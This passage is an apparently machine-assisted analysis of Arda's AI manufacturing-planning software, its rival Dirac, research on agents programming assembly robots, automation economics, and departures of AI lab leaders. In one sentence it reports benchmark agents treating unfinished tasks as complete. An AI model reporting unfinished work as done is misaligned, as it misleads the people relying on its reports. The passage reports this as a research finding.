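The two descriptions overlap more than the headlines suggest. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Former Research Chief Raises $70M to Automate Manufacturing With AI* (2026) quotes another part of the Journal's article, which said the software would coordinate machines and people throughout the process, from product design and manufacturability to finished goods. That process includes planning a manual line. McGrew also wrote at the launch that Arda had spent the past year building with Anduril as its design partner, an early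 customer that helps shape a product during development. That work therefore seems to have begun months before the Journal's article appeared.

In his launch post, quoted by Dina, McGrew puts manual production lines first and automated lines next. Some of the new funding is also for robotics models. The broad plan has probably stayed the same.

How the video model fits into Arda's plans is less clear. Arda's launch material describes agents that will program robots to carry out its assembly plans, which differs from having robots learn by watching people. Arda may be doing both, or may have dropped the video approach, or the Journal's sources may have made one research project sound like the whole company. A Slashdot commenter called the footage "a terrible information source" for the job. That seems too harsh, because video could record what workers do with their hands, though not how hard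 they push.

Starting with manual lines makes commercial sense in any case, because workers can notice bad instructions and customers can try the software without new machinery.

### From CAD files to instructions

Dina reported that McGrew told CNBC the product is an interface with an agent behind it. He compared its role in manufacturing engineering to that of Cursor, or Anthropic's model Claude, in programming. With those tools, a programmer asks for a change, the AI drafts it, and the programmer decides whether to keep it.

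Arda's agent starts by reading the CAD files, PDFs, product requirements and data from the customer's product lifecycle management (PLM) system, the database where a manufacturer keeps its designs and their revisions. From these it builds a single model of the product and its parts.

Without this step, the agent could produce a good assembly plan for the wrong battery. The step closely resembles the ontology McGrew helped invent at Palantir, although Arda hasn't used that word in its launch material.

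The agent then turns the model into a manufacturing plan. It works out the operations and their order, the tools and fixtures they need, and where to put the quality checks. It also lays out the stations and writes illustrated work instructions. For the invented drone from earlier, the wiring instruction might show the circuit board with its connectors highlighted.

Each step depends on the earlier ones, so engineers save work by reviewing them in order. If an engineer corrects a mistake in the assembly sequence before the agent lays out the stations, they don't have to fix the stations and pictures later as well.

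Arda combines its own models with open-source models and some frontier models, UA.News reported. The company hasn't published which models it uses for which jobs. It would be sensible to use a frontier model for difficult reasoning and smaller ones for routine work, such as reading part numbers out of PDFs. Open models also have an advantage in work with a weapons maker, because a company can run them on computers it controls without sending missile designs to an outside lab.

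### When the design changes

Dina reported that a design change can reach the factory floor without stopping production. Arda hasn't explained in detail how its software does this, but the drone example shows what any such tool has to do.

The software first compares the new CAD file with the old one and finds that the battery has moved into the bay under the board. It looks up every operation linked to the battery and to the parts it now touches, then reworks the order and the stations. Finally, it redraws only the affected instructions. The engineer should see a list of differences, much as a programmer does, to avoid rereading 60 pages to find the four that changed.

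When the change arrives, each station on a moving line may have a half-built drone with an old frame that has no battery bay. Workers need the old instructions for these drones and the new ones for the drones that follow. So the software has to link each version of the instructions to particular serial numbers, or the line has to run empty first, which stops production.

Product variants cause similar trouble all year. Anduril has about 30 core products and hundreds of variants, according to TBPN Digest's *Anduril and DRA announce multi-year deal to deploy AI-native manufacturing software* (2026), which seems to be a machine-written summary of an interview with Anduril's chief operating officer, Matt Grimm. For example, an Australian customer may need a different radio bracket than the US military does, even if the rest of the vehicle is identical.

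If a product has ten variants and the designers change a bolt they all share, updating the instructions takes 100 hours at 10 hours per set. The work is tedious, and an engineer is probably not reading very carefully by the ninth set, so software should do this kind of job much better than people.

### Where a plan goes wrong

The assembly order is the riskiest part of the plan. The drone's six tasks can be put in 720 orders, but only two work. The motors and the board go first, in either order, and the other four tasks must follow in a set order.

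Now suppose the agent notices that the battery sits on top of the board, so the board has to come first, but misses that the battery will cover the connectors for the motor wires. Without that second rule, 14 orders look valid, but 12 of them fail on the line.

Some of the 12 contain mistakes anyone would catch, such as wiring the motors after testing the drone. One looks reasonable on paper: motors, board, battery, wiring, cover, test. A worker would be the first to discover the problem, on finding nowhere to plug in a wire.

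An agent could easily make this mistake if it relied on geometry. Designers often leave loose wires out of the CAD model, so the space above the connectors looks empty. In a simulated disassembly, the battery would lift off without hitting anything, so the software would allow it to be installed at any time after the board.

CAD models can also make a movable part look stuck. A designer may draw a screw as a plain cylinder slightly wider than its hole, to represent the thread. The two shapes then overlap, and the screw registers as stuck in a simple collision check. The software has to recognise screws and treat them differently, or allow a small overlap everywhere and risk missing a real collision.

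Even a correct assembly order can be impossible to carry out. A motor may block the screwdriver's handle even though the screw fits. The plan may also need a fixture or an extra hand to hold a part up until the next one locks it in place. Checking for these problems requires models of the tools and the worker, which the product's design files don't include.

Documents can also conflict with each other. In an example from slides by Wegner, of the manufacturing software company Authentise, someone comments on a design that the team should use another supplier's material if deliveries run late. The software detects that this material conflicts with an assumption made when the part was qualified. An engineer can then approve the change, reject it, or ask for test evidence, and the system records who decided what. The slides are sales material, so they show how the process should work but give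 no evidence of how often the software catches such conflicts.

An agent that doesn't notice the conflict between the two documents has to pick one, and it may do so without telling anyone. That is worse than leaving a blank, because an engineer notices a blank but tends to approve a tidy picture of the wrong part.

In 2023, Arda's rival Dirac left about 20% of a set of instructions unautomated so that engineers could fill gaps and reorder steps, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). That share must be smaller now, given how much the models have improved. But the last steps to be automated are likely to be the awkward ones, which take a disproportionate amount of time.

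### What Anduril's figures measure

Anduril found that Arda cut the time for basic work instructions from 10 hours to 15 minutes. Harder engineering jobs went from as long as 30 hours to about 2.5.

The figures come from a customer that helped to design the product, and they measure time spent on individual engineering tasks. As Nexithon pointed out, they don't prove that the factory's output, costs or delivery times improved. The second figure also compares the maximum time before the software with the typical time after it, which overstates the usual gain. If the same work used to take 15 hours on average, the usual gain would be sixfold.

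It also isn't clear whether the 15 minutes includes the engineer's review. If it does, an engineer reviewing a 30-step set of instructions has at most 30 seconds per step, which is barely enough to catch a mistake such as installing the battery before the wiring. If it doesn't, the 15-minute figure overstates the time saved.

Before a changed design reaches the line, the factory also has to do things like wait for parts, make a deeper cradle and build a trial unit. Suppose a change takes 100 hours from the designer's decision to the first correct drone, and writing instructions takes 10 of them. Writing the instructions 40 times faster would cut those 10 hours to 15 minutes, but it would shorten the whole process by less than 10%, to 90.25 hours.

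The result depends heavily on how much of the process was writing in the first place:

| Share spent writing | Original time | Time with writing 40 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 hours | 90.25 hours |
| 30% | 100 hours | 70.75 hours |
| 50% | 100 hours | 51.25 hours |

The bottom row may be close to the truth for the engineers' own working time. Dirac (2026) announced that more than 100 manufacturing engineers at Anduril had been spending roughly half their time writing and updating instructions. At 40 hours a week each, 100 engineers would spend 2,000 hours a week on this. A 12-fold gain would reduce that to 167 hours and a 40-fold gain to 50, so either would free up the equivalent of more than 45 full-time engineers.

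That could also shorten the rest of the process, which the simple arithmetic leaves out. If a changed design used to wait two weeks for a free engineer, and engineers now have time to spare, most of that wait disappears. When updates take little work, manufacturers also have no reason to save them up. TBPN Digest reported that manufacturers who write instructions by hand often batch the updates about once or twice a year, so lines run on outdated information. It's hard to believe that a drone maker could wait that long for anything important, but small changes probably do pile up.

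Grimm went beyond the figures, saying that Anduril "would be behind on our production goals without it". He is in a position to know, but he was also helping a supplier launch. Anduril could settle the question by publishing the number of days between an approved design change and the first correct unit, before and after it adopted the software.

Research on other factories gives some reason for caution. PYMNTS described an MIT study which found that companies often add AI tools to a factory without changing the underlying process, so the software's recommendations clash with how people actually work. Kristina McElheran of the University of Toronto, a lead author, said that firms tend to grow faster after they adjust, but that the initial dip in productivity is "very real". An older plant may get its instructions in 15 minutes but still wait weeks for a committee to approve them. Anduril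 is probably better placed than most, because it built its factories recently and expects them to change.

### Dirac, with the same customer

Nine months before Arda's launch, Anduril announced a deal with another company for much the same job.

Dirac's BuildOS turns CAD files and parts lists into animated, step-by-step instructions (ManufacturingTomorrow, *Dirac Announces $10.7M in Funding & Strategic Partnership with Siemens*, 2025). On 19 January 2026, Dirac announced a multi-year deal in which Anduril had selected it as its "core partner" for AI-written work instructions. Anduril had looked at established vendors' products and considered building its own tool, which was a serious option for a company with about 280 people working on internal software.

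| | Dirac, January 2026 | Arda, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per set of instructions before | 12 business hours | 10 hours |
| Time after | 90 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Gain | 8-fold | 40-fold |
| Money announced | $10.7 million | $232 million |

Dirac's announcement calls its own gain "~10x", but 12 hours divided by 90 minutes is eight.

Arda looks much faster in this comparison, although the two companies may have measured different documents. It is also unclear why Arda's figure starts from 10 hours if Dirac had already cut the job to 90 minutes by January. The 10 hours may be for products that Dirac's software hadn't reached, since Anduril has more than 35 product lines and was still rolling BuildOS out. Or it may be for the old manual process, in which case Arda's improvement over the best available alternative is from 90 minutes to 15. That would still be a sixfold improvement,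 but it would save 75 minutes rather than nearly ten hours.

Grimm praised both Dirac and Arda. In January he called Dirac "the only team that understood this problem from first principles" and said it was becoming a core part of ArsenalOS, Anduril's manufacturing software. McGrew says Arda had already been working with Anduril for several months by then. In October Grimm said Anduril would be behind without Arda, which also runs inside ArsenalOS. Both quotes deserve about the same skepticism, because executives tend to be generous in suppliers' press releases.

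It isn't clear whether Anduril still uses Dirac. Arda and Dirac could be used together, with Arda planning the sequence and the stations and Dirac producing the instructions, but both companies claim to do most of that work. Dirac's announcement describes a single model of the product and the factory that includes stations, tools and material flow, with instructions that update when the design changes. Arda describes its own product in almost exactly the same way.

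Dirac and Arda may use different methods. Dirac claims that its AI "deterministically reasons" over structured data, which presumably means that the same CAD file always produces the same plan. Arda's agent is built on several kinds of language model, so it should handle a vague PDF or an engineer's incomplete request better, but it may give different answers to the same input. A factory would want Dirac's approach for torque settings and might prefer Arda's for almost everything else. Dirac could also add a language model, and Arda could add fixed rules.

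Dirac has other customers, including Ancra Aircraft, which AlleyWatch reported cut its time by 95%. AlleyWatch also reported that Dirac has a partnership with Siemens, a big supplier of the CAD and PLM software that manufacturers already use. The partnership could get Dirac into plants where nobody has heard of either start-up. Coatue and Founders Fund funded Dirac, so Founders Fund has backed both rivals and the customer they share.

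Dassault Systèmes, another big supplier, has its own AI agents for converting parts lists. Jeff Bezos's company Prometheus may also become a competitor, because planning how to build a product is an obvious job for the "artificial general engineer" it is trying to build. Bezos said in June that Prometheus had raised $12 billion for this work, Nexithon reported. That is about 50 times what Arda has raised.

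### Arda by McGrew's own standards

In June 2025, before Arda, McGrew told other founders that agents would become cheap, that models and hoarded data gave little protection, and that start-ups were safest where they had to deeply understand something outside the model.

It does badly on price. Writing instructions from a CAD file stops being a scarce skill once software can do it, and Dirac got to an eightfold gain with less than a twentieth of Arda's money. If an engineer costs $80 an hour, Arda's 15 minutes saves $780 on each set of instructions compared with doing the work by hand, but only $100 compared with a rival that takes 90 minutes. A customer who can choose either should pay at most roughly $100 extra for Arda's. If Dirac gets down to 30 minutes, that falls to $20.

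The harder engineering work looks like better business. Cutting a job from 30 hours to 2.5 saves $2,200 at the same rate, and fewer competitors can do this work. It also involves decisions that affect how many people and benches the line needs, and those decisions are worth more than the engineer's time.

Arda uses several models, as McGrew advised, so it can replace one that becomes expensive or falls behind. Its competitors can do the same, which is what he meant when he said a good model doesn't protect anyone.

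Data is a closer call. A plan derived from a CAD file saves only the work of deriving it, which a rival's agent can repeat. The corrections that engineers make during review are more valuable, because they record what the software got wrong and what an experienced person knew. After a year at Anduril, Arda should have thousands of them. But they describe weapons, they arguably belong to Anduril, and Arda may not be able to use them to help anyone else. Only the general lessons would carry over, such as checking for wires that the CAD file leaves out.

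McGrew also thought that frontier labs would leave most business problems alone because each one is too small. That is hard to reconcile with the pitch to investors that assembly planning is a way into a $3 trillion industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have probably noticed an opportunity of that size. His comparison with Claude and Cursor raises a further problem. Cursor built a business on other companies' models, and the labs then sold their own coding agents to the same programmers. If Arda's product is the Cursor of manufacturing, as McGrew calls it, he should expect the labs to compete with him too.

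The labs may well move slowly, though. They trained their models on coding partly because a computer can easily check code and because their own staff wanted the product, and neither reason applies to assembling a drone. A general agent that reads CAD files will probably appear anyway, since engineers would want one for many other jobs, and it might soon write the basic instructions well enough. Someone would still have to fit that agent into a factory's records and habits, which is the part McGrew recommended.

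This is where Arda does best by his standards. It spent a year inside a demanding manufacturer, with founders who had learned to work that way at Palantir. It now runs within the system that Anduril uses to plan production, so it should be hard to remove. But Dirac's software was also part of that system, and it was running within days, before anyone had connected it deeply to Anduril's other systems. Since Anduril can install a planning tool that quickly, it can probably try a third one.

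Work with a single customer can't show whether Arda has learned about factories in general or only about Anduril. In Palantir's terms, Arda has a working "gravel road" (a solution for one customer) and needs to prove that it has paved some of it (turned it into a general product). Nexithon reported that, as of 26 October, Arda had not disclosed its prices or how many customers were using the software. Arda said some of the new money would pay for deployments with electronics manufacturers and data-centre suppliers.

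Arda may already have one of these. DoNews' *Arda Industries获1.6亿美元A轮融资* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief, reported that a maker of data-centre power equipment also uses the software, but didn't name the company. A power cabinet would be a good test because it is mostly heavy copper bars and thick cables, the customer may order a slightly different one each time, and Arda would have learned very little from building drones about how far a wrist-thick cable can bend.

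## Arda's next step: assembly robots that can be reprogrammed in days

Arda's current product leaves the physical work to people, who can force a stiff cable into place and tell an engineer when the plan is wrong. Next, the company wants robots to do the physical work.

According to Nexithon Technologies, Arda is prototyping AI agents that program robots to carry out its assembly plans, one station at a time. The goal is an automated line that a manufacturer can update within days of a design change, instead of the three to six months that McGrew says it takes now. In the launch post that Dina quotes, McGrew promised lines that "can be reconfigured as quickly as human workers", which is a slightly harder target because he says people need a day.

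Arda hasn't said when it expects to reach either target. It also hasn't disclosed how long its prototype takes to automate a station or what that costs. Nexithon sensibly proposes testing whether a customer can put a revised design through a reprogrammed line in under a week.

Whether an assembly robot can be reprogrammed in days depends partly on how the product changes. If a drone's battery gets 5 mm longer and the gripper still fits, adapting the robot is mostly a software job. If the new battery bay leaves no room for the gripper's fingers, someone has to make new ones. Arda's planning software might at least reveal the problem while the designers can still widen the bay.

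### Writing the robot's program

One approach is to have an agent write the same kind of program that an integrator writes today. For the battery, it would go roughly like this:

1. The agent takes the battery's shape and final position from the CAD file, and the assembly order from the plan.
2. It chooses where to grip the battery and works out a path into the bay.
3. It writes the program in the robot maker's own language.
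4. It runs the program in a simulation of the station, looks for collisions and positions the arm can't reach, and corrects the code.
5. An engineer runs the result slowly on the real robot, measures where things actually are, and adjusts it.

The first four steps can start before anyone has made a new battery bay, which helps a lot when designers want to know within a week whether a change is practical.

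The agent needs manuals and working examples more than it needs recordings of robots. *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* used 106 tested programs from a vehicle company and the manual for RAPID, the language of ABB's industrial robots. Without that material, a language model wrote five programs that looked complete, but only one had valid content. Typical mistakes included instructions that don't exist in RAPID. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* (2025) notes that such proprietary languages have stricter rules than the code in most research on robots and language models.

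Valid code can still fail. In the RAPID study, the robot placed boxes with a suction cup, using a release height that suited a 100 mm tall box. When the workflow reused that height for a 200 mm box, the cup ended up 60 mm below the top of the box and did not release it. The arm could reach every position and the code had the right structure, so only the simulation revealed the problem. *Embodied CAD* (2026) describes similar errors by language models that build assemblies in CAD, such as measuring from the wrong reference point or placing every component in the same spot.

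Agents also do better when people have written good building blocks for them. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models and found that they succeeded less often as the researchers removed those blocks. This is probably manageable in a factory, because an engineer could write a routine that pushes until the force rises and then stops, and the agent could use it for every battery afterwards.

### Learning from demonstrations

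The alternative is to show the robot what to do. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers first train it on a large collection of recorded robot tasks. OpenVLA, for example, learned from 970,000 recordings of real robots (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, *CodeActionBench*, 2026).

To teach the robot the battery job, a person repeatedly steers it through the task, usually by remote control, and developers train the model further on recordings of these demonstrations. They then let the robot try, correct its failures by hand, and train the model again. This can be quick, since two hundred one-minute demonstrations take a little over three hours, plus the time to remove the battery after each one. The demonstrations can't start until the new part exists.

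A learned model can pick up skills that are hard to write down, like tilting a battery that sticks, but it often learns the scene along with the skill. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models kept a median of only 12–16% of their success when a simulated benchmark rearranged its layouts at random. OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra, controlling the robot through a set of tools, kept 87%, though it started from a lower success rate, averaging 34% on five of the tasks while the best learned model averaged 58%. Coping with new layouts still matters in factories, because designers rearrange production lines.

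Learned models are also harder to repair. If a written program releases the battery too high, an engineer can change a number. Fixing the same error in a learned model requires collecting more examples and retraining it, and the new version may be worse at something else.

Arda describes agents that program robots, which suggests that the robots would run written code. The company already has the CAD data and assembly plans this approach needs. But the video model that the Wall Street Journal reported in March suggests that the robots would learn from footage instead. Rivian, the electric carmaker, already collects factory footage for this purpose. According to Big Technology's *Rivian CEO*, workers in Rivian's plants wear cameras that supply data to Mind Robotics, a robot company that Rivian's chief executive, RJ Scaringe, founded in 2025.

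The two approaches can also work together. Code could bring the battery to the edge of the bay, and a learned skill could handle the last few millimetres. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *ENPIRE* that coding agents can combine the approaches this way on their own. One agent used ordinary motion planning to hover over a pair of scissors before grasping them and cutting a zip tie.

### How well agents assemble things now

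In the most relevant recent experiment, a general-purpose AI controlled the robot throughout the job. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Jia, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a robot arm, two cameras and a video of a person fitting eight parts together into four pairs. The parts started in random positions. The model examined images, wrote short programs, moved the arm and changed its approach when something went wrong. For example, when a tube fell over, the model picked it up at a 15-degree tilt so that it could set the tube down straight.

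It completed eight of ten trials, taking 37 minutes on average. Most of that was thinking time. In one 49-minute run, the robot was moving for less than a quarter of the time. A faster version that let the model send several moves at once completed all five of its trials, averaging 7.6 minutes, at a computing cost of $3.82 each.

That is impressive for a model with no training on the task, but too slow for the drone line. A station with four such fits would miss the six-minute takt time. The computing for 80 drones would also cost $306 a shift, about as much as an assembly worker. Cheaper models tended to be slower or less reliable. On an easier task with two pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in all five trials. Sol cost slightly less but took 14 minutes on average, compared with nine for Astra. The even cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded only once.

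A finished program avoids the bill because it runs without the model. Jia and colleagues compared their approach with two methods that produce such programs. *GaP* (2026) has agents assemble a program from ready-made skills and refine it in simulation. ASPIRE also refines its programs on the real robot before finalizing them.

| Method | Two pairs, simulated | Two pairs, real | Four pairs, simulated | Four pairs, real |
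|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaP | 8 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 25 | 0 of 10 |
| ASPIRE | 25 of 25 | 2 of 5 | 20 of 25 | 0 of 10 |
| AI in charge throughout | not tested | 5 of 5 | not tested | 8 of 10 |

ASPIRE's results show the risk of shipping robot programs after checking them only in simulation. A perfect score in simulation fell to two successes out of five on the real arm.

The comparison puts fixed programs at a disadvantage, though. Jia and colleagues adapted the competing methods to a new robot themselves, and they moved the parts between trials. A factory would hold each part in a fixture, so there would be much less variation. When ASPIRE's program did work, it took 2.9 minutes instead of 9.2.

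Ge and colleagues found a similar gap in simulated tasks such as pouring and stacking. With the same tools, programs written in advance succeeded 24% of the time, while agents that chose each action after seeing the result of the last one succeeded 56% of the time.

The approach with the best results would also be the hardest for a factory to accept. Manufacturers want a program that does the same thing every time, so that an engineer can approve it and a safety assessor can certify the station. An agent that improvises while handling a lithium battery could do something nobody has assessed. One compromise is to let the agent experiment during set-up, save the program that works, and bring the agent back only after a fault.

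Xiao and colleagues offer the best evidence that set-up could take days or less. Their agents trained a robot to put pins into 4 mm holes, changing the training code and running new trials without human help. The agents had to reach 50 successes in a row. One robot took more than an hour and a half to get close to perfect, while eight robots working in parallel took about 40 minutes. They also taught robots to seat graphics processors in a motherboard, which is close to the data-centre work that Arda wants.

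Those times leave out some of the set-up. People first had to help the agents build a way to reset the task and tell success from failure. For the pins, the automatic check combined camera images with the gripper's height and an estimate of force. All three agents solved a block-pushing task in simulation, but the two weaker ones failed it on a real robot.

In another test, Lyu and colleagues gave agents 25 simulated tasks, and the best configuration succeeded in 73% of attempts. Common failures included misaligning objects, dropping them, and treating unfinished tasks as complete. In *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), the best agent fully completed 51% of its tasks and acted on the wrong object in 24% of runs. Fixtures and parts trays would prevent many of these mistakes, but a robot could still treat a connector as plugged in when it isn't.

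Neither Jia's nor Xiao's team had a robot drive a screw or route a cable. Factories have automated screwdriving for decades, but Not Boring describes assembling wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that connect a machine's parts, as among the hardest manufacturing jobs to automate. The closest task to cabling in Jia and colleagues' tests was folding a towel. The robot succeeded in all five trials when it could fold one side at a time, but it took 51 minutes on average. When both arms had to fold together, it succeeded in three of five. Wiring the drone will probably be one of the last jobs on the line that robots take over.

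These experiments also lasted only minutes or hours, while a factory robot has to work for months. Companies have run robots for longer on simpler jobs. The robot maker Figure said in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant over about 1,250 hours. There is less evidence on assembly itself. BetaKit's *Autonomique says backflipping robots are not the point* reported in June 2026 that AI-directed robots were assembling chassis and suspension parts on a production line in Ontario, but it gave no success rates or running hours.

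### Twenty steps at 99%

If a robot gets each step right 99% of the time and failures are independent, it will assemble a 20-step product without a fault only about 82% of the time (0.99^20).

| Success per step | Units with no fault after 20 steps | Drones with a fault, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 94.6% | 33% | 54 |
| 99% | 82% | 15 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 1.6 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.16 |

The first row roughly matches GPT-6 Astra's slower trials, where completing four pairs 80% of the time implies a success rate of about 94.6% per pair. The faster version succeeded in all five trials, but this is weak evidence of reliability, because a robot with a true success rate of 87% would do the same about half the time. To be reasonably confident that a robot reaches 99%, a manufacturer would need about 300 consecutive successes.

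A fault needn't ruin the drone if the robot detects it and tries again. If each independent attempt has a 95% success rate, a single retry raises the overall rate to 99.75%. This makes reliable fault detection almost as valuable as a better gripper. A retry doesn't help, however, if the first attempt damages a part, for example by pinching the battery lead.

Retries can also make a success rate look better than it is. *ENPIRE* reports 99% on several tasks, but it counts a run as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries. With eight independent tries, a robot that succeeds only 44% of the time would reach 99%. The robots could learn from each miss, so their attempts weren't independent, and their first-try rate may have been much higher. A production manager would still want to know the first-try rate, because every retry uses up takt time.

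### When a million-dollar station pays off

Nexithon estimates that automating one station costs close to $1 million, most of it presumably for integration rather than the robot. Scaringe told Big Technology that a manufacturer would gladly pay $50,000 a year for a robot that works three shifts. At that price, $1 million would pay for one robot for 20 years.

Suppose a $1 million station replaces two workers on each of three shifts. Each worker costs $75,000 a year, so the station saves $450,000 in a year without interruptions. The design changes once a year. While engineers adapt the station, they cost $60,000 a month and people do the job by hand, which also loses $37,500 a month in savings. Each month of reconfiguration therefore costs $97,500. (Apart from the price of the station, these figures are invented, and they leave out interest and maintenance.)

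| Time to reconfigure | Net saving per year | Time to earn back $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −$135,000 | never |
| 3 months | $157,500 | 6.3 years |
| 1 month | $352,500 | 2.8 years |
| 5 days | $434,000 | 2.3 years |

The station loses money every year if reconfiguration takes longer than about 4.6 months, which is within McGrew's range of three to six months. This estimate is generous because it assumes the company can find six trained workers for those months and then do without them.

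With one redesign a year, most of the benefit comes from cutting reprogramming time to a month. Cutting it further, to days, matters more for products that change more often. If the design changes three times a year, a station takes 6.3 years to pay for itself when each reprogramming takes a month, and 2.5 years when it takes five days.

Fast reprogramming alone wouldn't make the robots pay off quickly at every factory. A plant with a single shift would save $150,000 a year before reconfiguration costs, so it would need more than seven years to recover its investment even if each reconfiguration took five days. At the three-shift plant, payback would take 4.7 years instead of 2.3 if one of the two workers on each shift had to stay to clear faults. Arda would also have to reduce the cost of the first installation. That seems achievable if its agents do much of the engineering, and a $300,000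 station in the original three-shift example would pay for itself in about eight months.

A flexible station could also move to another product when demand shifts. Anduril is a good customer for this because it expected to build an uncrewed aircraft, a smaller drone and a cruise missile in one factory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins*.

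### Shenzhen in West Texas

McGrew's larger ambition is "a fully automated version of Shenzhen in West Texas", as Nexithon quotes him. The News reports his argument that building smartphones in the United States brings American jobs, because no American assembles them now.

That is right as far as it goes. A Texas factory can't displace American workers by making something that was previously imported, and it would need technicians, engineers and builders. But a fully automated factory employs few assemblers by definition. If a line with 50 technicians in Texas replaced one with 1,000 workers in Shenzhen, the United States would gain 50 jobs at the factory, and perhaps more at suppliers.

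Robots may not move electronics assembly out of Asia, because wages are only part of the reason it is there. The venture capital firm a16z estimates that materials make up 30–70% of a product's unit cost, compared with 15–30% for direct labour in labour-intensive work. If a gadget costs $200 to make, including $120 of parts and $40 of labour, robots could save at most $40, minus the cost of the robots, and the parts would still come largely from Asia.

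An Asian factory could buy the same robots. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and its manufacturers, such as the container maker CIMC, are also using AI agents for production planning. If both countries automate, China would lose the advantage of cheap labour but would still have the advantage of its suppliers.

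Those suppliers took decades and a lot of money to build. Movers & Makers' *Manufacturing Investment Strategy 2025* (2025), a podcast interview with the journalist Patrick McGee, puts Apple's investment in Chinese manufacturing at $55 billion a year and says US factories struggle to find equipment. Slow supply also limits the benefit of quick reconfiguration, because a robot reprogrammed for a new battery in two days will sit idle if the connector takes two weeks to arrive.

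An automated American factory can still compete on speed. TechRadar's *This American factory claims to beat Chinese PCB suppliers on speed* describes CircuitHub, a Massachusetts company whose machines send each circuit board on its own route, so they don't need to stop and change over between designs. CircuitHub compared an order for five motor-controller boards with a typical fast supplier in Shenzhen:

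| | CircuitHub | Shenzhen supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Price, delivered to the United States | $630 | about $465, including tariffs |
| Delivery time | 4 days | 9 days |

The example is the company's own and covers only one order, but it suggests who would pay for an automated Shenzhen in Texas. An engineering team waiting for five prototypes may pay 35% more to get them five days sooner, while a company ordering a million phones probably won't. Vernon argues in *Manufacturing and the US Economy* that the United States is good at making large volumes of products that rarely change, but poor at making custom parts quickly. Arda is aiming at that weakness, though McGrew's smartphone is a poor example of it.

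Research on earlier robots gives some support to both McGrew and his critics. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020) found that one more industrial robot per thousand US workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), by Dauth and colleagues, found that job gains in services offset the jobs lost in manufacturing in Germany. These studies mostly cover robots in industries the two countries already had, so they don't test McGrew's case directly. Faber's *Robots and Reshoring* (2020) comes closer, finding that robots used in other countries reduced employment in the Mexican areas most exposed to them. This fits the idea that automation can bring work back from abroad.

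But Arda can't confine its robots to products that Americans don't make. Its first customer, Anduril, already builds weapons in the United States with American workers, and a robot that fits a drone's battery does a job that one of those workers could have done. Anduril is growing fast enough that it may hire fewer people rather than lay anyone off. More jobs are at risk at established manufacturers. Scaringe said that a Rivian plant has 6,000 robots and 7,000 people, and that more advanced robots could do all of those people's jobs, though he expects the change to take decades. Vikrant Tomar, the chief executive of the company behind the Ontario robots, first told BetaKit that the robots were meant to replace workers. After the article came out, he emailed to say that they were meant to complement workers.

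## Where other leaders of AI labs have gone since 2024

McGrew is one of many senior people who have left AI labs in the past three years. Most of the others still work on AI itself, at new labs or old ones.

### Twelve departures

The table covers people who ran research or technology, or led a research team, at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta or xAI, and who left in 2024 or later. It follows this rule because a few hand-picked founders who went into industry could look like a trend. The funding figures show each company's latest completed round and exclude deals still under discussion.

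| Person | Former role | New work | Field | Latest money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence | General AI | Several billion dollars, July 2026 | $32 billion (April 2025) |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer, OpenAI | Thinking Machines Lab | General AI | $2 billion, July 2025 | $12 billion |
| John Schulman | Co-founder and team leader, OpenAI | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines | General AI | As above | As above |
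| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist, Google | Discovery Loop | Automated research | $1.2 billion, December 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Oriol Vinyals | Co-leader of Gemini, Google DeepMind | Discovery Loop | Automated research | As above | As above |
| Liam Fedus | Vice president of research, OpenAI | Periodic Labs | Materials and physics | $300 million, September 2025 | $1.3 billion (reported) |
| Ekin Dogus Cubuk | Leader of materials and chemistry team, Google DeepMind | Periodic Labs | Materials and physics | As above | As above |
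| Behnam Neyshabur | Leader of a science team, Anthropic | Mirendil | AI for science | $1 billion, November 2026 | Undisclosed |
| Bob McGrew | Chief research officer, OpenAI | Arda | Factory planning | $160 million, October 2026 | $1.5 billion |
| Jan Leike | Co-leader of a safety team, OpenAI | Anthropic | AI safety | None | None |
| Barret Zoph | Head of post-training, OpenAI | Thinking Machines, then OpenAI again | General AI | None | None |
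| Lilian Weng | Head of safety research, OpenAI | Thinking Machines, then OpenAI again | General AI | None | None |

Eight of the twelve leaders listed come from OpenAI and none from Meta or xAI, so any pattern mostly reflects OpenAI. The list is also incomplete. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and David Silver, who led work on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, have also left to found AI research companies. Including them would make McGrew's choice look more unusual.

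### New general-purpose labs

Sutskever was one of the board members who moved to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, but he soon said he regretted it. He left OpenAI in May 2024, as Metz reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2024). A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which aims to build a safe AI that is more capable than people.

By July 2026 SSI had gone two years without releasing a product or giving a public demonstration, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). It was valued at $32 billion in April 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia has since invested several billion dollars, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*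 (2026) puts the total raised at $7 billion.

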